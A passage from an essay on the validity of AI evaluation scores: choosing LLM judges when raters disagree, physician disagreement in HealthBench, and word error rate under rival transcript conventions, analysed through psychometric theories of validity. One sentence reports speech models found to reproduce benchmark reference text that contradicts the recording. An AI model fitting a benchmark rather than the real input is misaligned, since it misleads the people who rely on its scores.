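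Judge A matches the physicians' forced choices on 60 of 100 replies and judge B matches them on 80, so the usual check selects judge B. Yet judge B made 20 plain mistakes and judge A made none. Comparing response sets instead reverses the result, because judge A matches on all 100 replies and judge B on only 40.

Guerdan and colleagues ran simulations to see when such reversals matter. They simulated human raters and a range of judges, chose a judge by each measure of agreement, and checked how often its decisions to allow or suppress a text matched the raters' decisions. Measures that counted matches with the raters' most common answer became unreliable when raters and judges leaned in opposite directions on cases open to more than one answer.

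Careless errors did less damage than the researchers expected, even at a rate of 30%. They affect only the human ratings, so they usually change the ranking of the judges little, whereas people and judges both have habits for breaking ties. The number of ratings mattered a great deal. With one rating per item, the decision differed from that of the whole simulated population for 30% of items. For choosing a judge, one rating per item on a task with an option for every response set was as useful as three on a task without such options.

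In the final version of their work, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They report that, in the worst case, the judge chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed 31% worse than the one chosen by comparing response sets. In an example on the project's code page, lguerdan's *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under the forced-choice method.

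The comparison favors response sets because the researchers also used them to define good performance. For example, a text counts as toxic if more than a chosen share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. Forced choices might work better for a company that wants to predict which single button its moderators will press. The case for response sets is stronger when the aim is to find every text that a substantial share of people could reasonably object to.

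Some of the evidence also depends on assumptions about what raters would have ticked. One dataset, a public collection of online comments, contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The earlier version compared five judges on these comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the humans' decisions best if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or more. Collecting real response sets avoids this assumption. An estimate on the code page is that about 100 items rated with both forced choices and response sets are enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well.

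Someone still has to set the threshold. At 50%, the hospital in the earlier example treats the two groups of physicians differently, but at 30% it withholds the reply in both cases. The threshold is a policy about how much reasonable doubt to tolerate. Reports need to state it beside the score, just as they need to state the transcript style beside a word error rate.

### Whether better instructions would end the disagreement

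One could object that careful benchmark makers wouldn't need any of this, because if eight out of ten physicians can't decide whether "see someone if this gets worse" is clear advice to see a doctor, the criterion is badly written. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, calls a task ambiguous if it lacks context and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

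HealthBench offers some support for the objection. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these labels with the disagreements in 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
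| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement among physicians, but genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. That makes sense, because physicians who don't know which of two treatments works better can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The number of avoidable disagreements is more useful for deciding whether to rewrite the conversations. If complete information lowered the third group's disagreement rate to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall from 19% to 13%, eliminating about 500 of some 1,640 disagreements. That reduction would be worthwhile, but about two-thirds of the disagreements would remain.

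Even this estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits. The conversations in the three groups differ in other ways, and some of the vaguer ones may be medically harder to judge. GDPval gives another reason to doubt that clear instructions are enough. Experts rated 89% of its prompts as well specified, yet experts comparing the finished work agreed only 71% of the time. But the prompts described the work to be done, which isn't the same as giving a rule for weighing accuracy against layout. The code page's answer to the objection is that refinement can reduce the problem but can rarely remove it for qualities such as helpfulness.

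An experiment could show how much refinement helps. Researchers could take several hundred cases on which HealthBench's physicians split, add the missing context and define the vague terms, and randomly assign new physicians to rate either the original or the revised version. Each physician would choose one answer (a forced choice) and also tick every answer they considered reasonable (a response set). If poor instructions were the problem, physicians with the revised version would tick a single answer more often, and more of them would tick the same one. If they still ticked both answers, the revision would not have settled which one was right.

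Some physicians should also rate the same version twice, a few weeks apart. No physician in the HealthBench data judged a case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements come from physicians who would contradict themselves. It could be many, since in one study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. The model used as a judge should get the same check, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models used as judges are inconsistent with themselves.

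To distinguish bad wording from rival conventions, two teams of physicians should also revise the criteria without seeing each other's work, and separate groups should grade the same replies with each version. A single rewritten criterion might produce agreement only because it adopts one convention, for instance by stating that advice to see a doctor must include a time limit. Another team might choose differently, as the two panels of radiologists did with their thresholds. If both versions produce the same grades, the original wording was probably at fault. If graders agree within each version but the two versions produce different grades, the teams have written down different conventions.

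## What theories of measurement say about these scores

Two teams of physicians could write rival criteria that each produced perfectly consistent grades, but that consistency would not establish what the grades measured. Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer than AI researchers, because nobody can check an anxiety score against the anxiety itself. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, refers to a century of disagreement about validity. Word error rate (WER) is a good case for comparing the main theories because its arithmetic is so simple. The question for each theory is whether WER measures transcription accuracy when a recording has several legitimate transcripts.

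### A separate quantity for each convention

Operationalism is the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom traces this view to Percy Bridgman's 1927 work. For an operationalist, "intelligence" means the steps that lead to a score on a test such as the Stanford-Binet.

On this view, Rev's verbatim mode has a verbatim WER of 8.03% on podcasts and a non-verbatim WER of 12.33%. The two figures measure different properties, as height and weight do, so they don't conflict, and there is no fact about which one is the system's accuracy.

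The operationalist view that each set of rules defines its own quantity fits the advice to print the convention beside the score, but it produces far too many quantities. Rev writes "m- m- movies" and TranscribeMe writes "m-m-movies", so each company's verbatim references would define a different quantity. Artificial Analysis would have created more quantities when it revised its rules for numbers in April and May 2026. Most people would call those revisions improvements, because the older rules penalised correct transcripts. An operationalist can't, because on that view the rules define accuracy, so the older rules can't have measured it wrongly.

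*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses a milder version, which lets researchers treat two measures as one if they behave alike. Cronbach and Meehl note that this is safe only when the two correlate so closely that neither has any reliable variation of its own. Verbatim and non-verbatim WER fail this test because they rank Rev's two modes in opposite orders, so researchers must either keep both quantities or investigate what underlies them.

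### A network of tested relations

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases in which no available criterion fully defines the quality a test is meant to measure. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. For instance, people whose palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam should score higher on a test of proneness to anxiety. Scores should also be nearly unrelated to social class. If they are not, the test may be measuring academic ambition instead.

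A network for transcription accuracy might include the predictions that WER rises with background noise, that editors take longer to correct transcripts with a higher WER, and that readers misunderstand them more often. The test of workplace speech described earlier provides some evidence against relying on WER alone, because two systems with nearly the same WER differed widely in how many exact values, such as phone numbers, they got right.

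Users with different purposes would also draw different networks. For someone dictating emails, an accurate transcript should need little editing before it goes out. For a speech therapist, it should give the right percentage of disfluencies. If a system deletes every false start, its transcripts will do well on the first prediction and badly on the second. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same situation with a test of aggressiveness. One psychologist uses the word only for open attacks on others, while another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces one that the test works and the other that it doesn't. They conclude that public validation is impossible unless users accept substantially the same network.

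They also argue that the criterion deserves no special trust. In one example, researchers compare a drawing test for rigidity with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because he had straightened a crooked desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the drawing test. A reference transcript is similar, because it is one professional's reading of the recording.

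A measure can replace the criterion people first used to judge it. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed roughly with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and made it possible to find regularities that people had missed, such as the steady melting points of materials. Speech systems could in the same way become better than transcribers at recognising unclear words, since a recording offers ways to check who was right. But no such regularity would show whether a transcript should include "um".

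### A cause behind the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the idea that validity depends on a network. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Inflammation at the root of a tooth meets both conditions, because it destroys bone and the missing bone darkens the X-ray.

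For speech recognition, whether WER is a valid measure depends on which attribute it is meant to measure. Systems plausibly differ in how well they recognise words and in how readily they write down disfluencies, and both affect WER. Wagner and colleagues' model shows the effect of style, since its WER against the same references was half as high with style tags as without them.

The definition requires an attribute to cause differences in the scores, but not to be their only cause. WER is therefore a valid measure of word recognition, even against a reference in the wrong style. Borsboom accepts this consequence. In that account, a test is either valid or not, and bias and unreliability have no direct bearing on its validity. They affect how well the test measures the attribute, which is a separate question.

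A theory under which a badly biased score counts as valid would be of little help to a buyer. It is more useful to researchers, because it directs them to the processes that produce the score. GOLD WER and the content loss rate are both attempts to remove one cause of the score and leave the other. GOLD WER covers only the stretches where the verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts agree.

If "transcription accuracy" means closeness to the one correct transcript, no such attribute exists where several transcripts are legitimate, and Borsboom doesn't see how the question of validity could arise. The same applies to referral limits set by convention, such as those for deposits in the retina.

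In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh define a test as valid if its scores measure the attribute it is meant to measure. They show that whether a test is valid therefore depends on what "measure" means, because three theories of measurement set different conditions for measuring something. By the strictest of the three, which requires relations that people can observe directly, IQ tests don't measure anything.

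### Uses and consequences

Most testing specialists now apply validity to how scores are interpreted and used, a position that Samuel Messick gave its broadest form in 1989. In his 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he calls validity an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. A test can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure or by letting something irrelevant affect the result. For example, a history exam in difficult English gives low marks to pupils who know the history but read poorly.

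What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, transcribing disfluencies is part of the construct if the transcript is for a therapist, but not if the speaker wants a clean email.

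Messick also treats the social consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but harm counts against the test only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Harm that follows from an accurate score is a policy problem. Suppose a company abandons a product for people with aphasia after seeing the 21.68-point gap between non-fluent speakers and controls for Rev's verbatim mode. If the product was for dictating emails, the score was informative and the decision is open to moral criticism. If it was for speech therapists, the company used the wrong reference, and the harm is evidence against the company's interpretation of the score.

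According to *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998), a fair test must measure the construct comparably well in each group. WER fails this condition as a measure of word recognition if a style mismatch adds more points to one group's error rate than to the other's, as it does in that 21.68-point gap.

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue more broadly in *The Benchmark Trap* that prominent benchmarks become de facto standards, so laboratories build systems to suit them and outsiders take their labels for facts. Their case is mostly philosophical, but there is some direct evidence from speech recognition, where Lebryk and colleagues found models that reproduced the reference text even when it conflicted with the recording. By Messick's account, a leaderboard is less valid if it encourages this behaviour.

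Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this puts two incompatible concerns under one word: whether a score means what people say it means, and whether they should use it for some purpose. The distinction helps when, say, an accurate speech system is too expensive for a hospital. It is harder to maintain when a tester chooses the reference transcripts, because the tester has to know whether they are for therapists or for people writing emails before deciding which words count as errors. The use therefore helps determine what the score means.

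Michael Kane's approach deals with this by making people write the use down. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed that the details of an interpretation should determine which evidence it needs. Someone who wants to rely on a score sets out each step from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision, and then tests the assumptions. For a group of researchers who need verbatim interview transcripts, the argument for Rev's verbatim mode might run like this:

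| Step | Claim | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system has a WER of 8.03% on the podcasts | The references follow the style the researchers need |
| 2 | It will do about as well on their interviews | Interviews resemble podcasts in sound and speech |
| 3 | They will spend less time on corrections | WER predicts correction time |
| 4 | They should buy it | The savings exceed the price |

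For a podcast host who wants readable text, the argument fails at step 1. Better evidence about correction time or price can't repair it, because strong support for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weakness in another (Kane, quoted in Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, 2026). Kane also holds that an interpretation isn't valid if it isn't well defined, so "This system is 92% accurate" isn't a valid interpretation until someone adds the missing details.

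Reynolds adds that good evidence for every step is not enough if one step does not lead to the next. Suppose one study shows that a system has a low WER against non-verbatim references, and another shows that therapists work faster with accurate verbatim transcripts. Both studies could be sound, but together they give a clinic no reason to buy the system, because "accurate" means close to a non-verbatim reference in the first study and close to the exact words spoken in the second.

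### How much the definition leaves open

Physical measurement has a similar problem. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand. If its definition is incomplete, several values may satisfy it, and they call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. For example, a steel bar one metre long expands by about 0.012 millimetres for each degree Celsius. If a customer asks for its length without giving a temperature, and the workshop may be anywhere between 15°C and 25°C, the answer is uncertain by about 0.12 millimetres, however accurate the ruler is. The customer can reduce this uncertainty by specifying a temperature, such as 20°C.

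"The WER of Rev's verbatim mode on podcasts" is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't specify a transcript style. The WER could be 8.03% or 12.33% depending on the style, and scoring more podcasts wouldn't remove the difference. The WER-Range, which reports the lowest and highest scores across legitimate conventions, therefore looks like an estimate of definitional uncertainty.

The range is a rough estimate, because it also includes transcribers' mistakes and covers only the conventions that someone has tried. Adding another house style can only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

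The margin of uncertainty also depends on the system, so no single margin will fit every system on a leaderboard. The podcast scores are 1.6 points apart for OpenAI's service and 4.3 points apart for Rev's verbatim mode. Metal bars differ in the same way, since Invar, a nickel alloy, expands about a tenth as much as steel when heated.

Ranges can also mislead when people compare systems. On the podcasts, Rev's verbatim mode beats NVIDIA's Parakeet-CTC by 3.99 points on the verbatim references and by 0.57 on the non-verbatim ones, even though their ranges overlap (8.03% to 12.33% for Rev, 12.02% to 12.90% for Parakeet). Two systems in the same test share a reference, just as two bars in the same workshop share a temperature, so testers should calculate the difference under each convention. Between Rev's verbatim mode and OpenAI's service, the difference runs from 3.18 points in Rev's favour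 to 2.71 in OpenAI's. The missing definition leaves the winner open only in this comparison.

Definitional uncertainty disappears when a customer specifies a transcription style, so testers shouldn't average it out as if it were random noise. The mean of a verbatim and a non-verbatim score doesn't measure accuracy in either style. Likewise, the spread in the sepsis model's AUROC, from 0.85 to 0.94, matters to someone who asks how well it predicts "sepsis" without defining it, but not to a hospital that has specified the SEP-1 definition.

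### Where the convention enters

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a scheme for finding the point at which someone chose the convention. They adapted it from political science, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Example from speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a term | All the meanings of "transcription accuracy" |
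| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, linked to things people can observe | How closely the text matches every word and fragment spoken |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | A style guide, transcribers, normalisation rules and the WER formula |
| Measurements | The results | 8.03% |

The choice between verbatim and non-verbatim transcription belongs at the second level, because it determines what accuracy means. Whether to write a stutter with hyphens or spaces belongs at the third, since both forms record the same sounds. Wallach and colleagues separate these levels partly so that more people can join the debate. Someone with aphasia can say whether a transcript should include false starts, but few users could comment on the software that aligns two transcripts.

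Benchmark makers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. If they order transcripts with a vendor's default settings, they are in effect defining accuracy by the vendor's best-selling product. Wallach and colleagues describe the same problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of stereotyping in language models. The online workers who built the tests had only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted.

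The scheme also helps sort disagreements about sepsis. SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 define the condition differently, so a dispute over which to use is about the concept. A team that says it uses Sepsis-3 but substitutes the quick bedside check, qSOFA, has a problem with its instrument.

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that practical limits often lead researchers to revise the concept they are measuring. Artificial Analysis, for example, left broken-off words out of its verbatim references because they were too ambiguous, and that practical difficulty changed what "verbatim" meant.

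Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks gives some idea of how often the second level is missing or disputed. In the review, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Harmlessness, for example, is contested. Of the publications, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark measured the intended quality, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar qualities. Deciding what is contested is a matter of judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 publications, their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

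The review excluded benchmarks that require audio, so it does not directly cover speech recognition. Even if it had included them, its question about definitions might not have revealed the problem, because "transcription accuracy" sounds uncontroversial and people discover that they disagree only when they have to decide how to handle a false start.

### Benchmarks that agree with one another

Researchers can also test validity by comparing benchmarks. Two measures of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should give less similar results (discriminant validity). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined these checks in a table that crosses several traits with several methods. If scores agree mainly when they share a method, the method probably explains much of the agreement.

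In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, or that were too sensitive to answer formatting.

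The safety benchmarks often failed to converge. Those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content frequently had correlations near or below zero with others in the same group. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other but often failed to discriminate, because tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with other tests of reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular measure of bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

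When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of a shared scoring format and a shared concept together, format had the larger coefficient (0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and that of concept disappeared. Benchmarks graded by language models may therefore agree partly because those models grade in similar ways.

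The results need some care because Desai and colleagues assigned the concepts themselves, often from vague descriptions, and didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make a strong model do well on everything. They also warn that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may reflect how varied safety is, rather than poor design. Cronbach and Meehl had similarly pointed out that a low correlation can't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the idea behind both.

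A more important limit here is that two benchmarks can correlate highly simply because they share a convention. McNamara and colleagues' results are enough to build a small version of Campbell and Fiske's table, because each of the six system configurations has scores for two sets of recordings and two transcript styles. The figures below are rank correlations calculated from those scores.

| What the two sets of scores share | Rank correlations | Average |
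|---|---|---|
| Style only | 0.89 (verbatim), 0.49 (non-verbatim) | 0.69 |
| Recordings only | 0.54 (podcasts), −0.09 (earnings calls) | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.77, −0.37 | 0.20 |

Scores agreed better across different recordings with references in the same style than across the same recordings with references in different styles. With six rows, two of them modes of one service, a single change of rank can move these figures a lot, as the 0.77 shows. Still, a company could easily publish the verbatim correlation of 0.89 as proof that its new test of earnings calls measures transcription accuracy. The figure would be real, but it wouldn't help a customer who wants readable minutes, because the verbatim ranking on the calls has almost no relation to the non-verbatim ranking this customer needs.

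A convergence test is therefore much more informative if the benchmarks follow different conventions, or if one of them uses a different kind of evidence, such as the time an editor spends on corrections. Latent class models need the same precaution, because tests that tend to make the same errors can look more accurate than they are.

### Whether an answer can still be wrong

A critic might say that if transcripts with and without "um" can both be right, no output can be wrong, since a developer can always claim to be following some other convention. Cronbach and Meehl answered a similar worry from "toughminded" colleagues, who feared that construct validation would let people make untestable claims. They replied that a claim must be connected to observations by explicit, public steps, and that nobody can maintain it if the results keep going against it.

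For a transcript, the public steps are a written style guide and a recording that anyone can play. If the speaker said "bank", "I was going to the band" is wrong under every style guide. An output contains an error under all the accepted conventions when it matches none of the references they allow, as is the case for most possible outputs. The merged reference for the bank sentence includes four versions, while a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10¹⁸ possible six-word outputs. On the real podcasts, every system had an error rate above 5% even against the merged references.

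Even when two conventions are both acceptable, people can't switch between them at will. Britain and France have equally good rules about which side of the road to drive on, but a driver who keeps left in Paris is making a mistake. Similarly, a customer who orders a verbatim transcript can complain about a missing "um", even if the next customer would want it left out.

The objection is stronger when nobody controls which conventions count. A company could write a style guide that permits everything its system tends to do. Choi and colleagues' conditions of legitimacy would exclude a guide designed after the fact to favour one system, but outsiders may find it hard to prove that the company wrote it for that purpose.

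It is also stronger for tasks with many good answers. Four versions of the bank sentence are easy to list, but a student's paragraph can have hundreds of fluent rewrites, so people have to judge each one against rules instead of matching it with a reference. They can still use those rules to identify errors, such as the fluent rewrite that changed having a hereditary disease to having only a genetic predisposition.

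### Five verdicts on word error rate

The theories lead to different answers about WER, and each gives a benchmark maker something different to do next.

| Theory | Does WER measure transcription accuracy? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | It measures a separate quantity under each convention | Name the convention beside every score |
| Cronbach and Meehl | Only for users who expect the same things of an accurate transcript | Test whether WER predicts those things |
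| Messick | It depends on the evidence for a particular use, including the effects of that use | Compare groups, and watch how developers respond to the benchmark |
| Kane | Not until someone states the interpretation and use | Write out the argument and test its weakest assumption |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Yes for word recognition, but no if it means closeness to the only correct transcript | Separate recognition from style |

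None of these theories treats agreement between transcribers as sufficient. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high consistency within a test can lower its validity if the construct is broader than the questions. The theories also don't support an unqualified claim about accuracy based on a score against one convention. An operationalist would object that the claim refers to a different quantity from the one measured, Kane would object that it is undefined, and Borsboom and colleagues would object that style also affects the score.

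The theories disagree most clearly about a score computed against a reference that doesn't suit the customer, such as the 12.33% for Rev's verbatim mode when a researcher needs verbatim text. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the score is a valid but biased measure of word recognition. By Kane's, it is invalid as a guide to what the researcher should buy. An operationalist would see nothing wrong with the score and would tell the researcher to look up the one computed against a verbatim reference.

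Kane's approach is the most useful for choosing a product, because it requires the buyer to check the reference first. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know why two systems swap ranks when the reference changes. The engineer needs to separate recognition errors from style errors, following Borsboom and colleagues' theory, because more training on noisy recordings might reduce recognition errors, while a simple style setting could remove many of the style errors.
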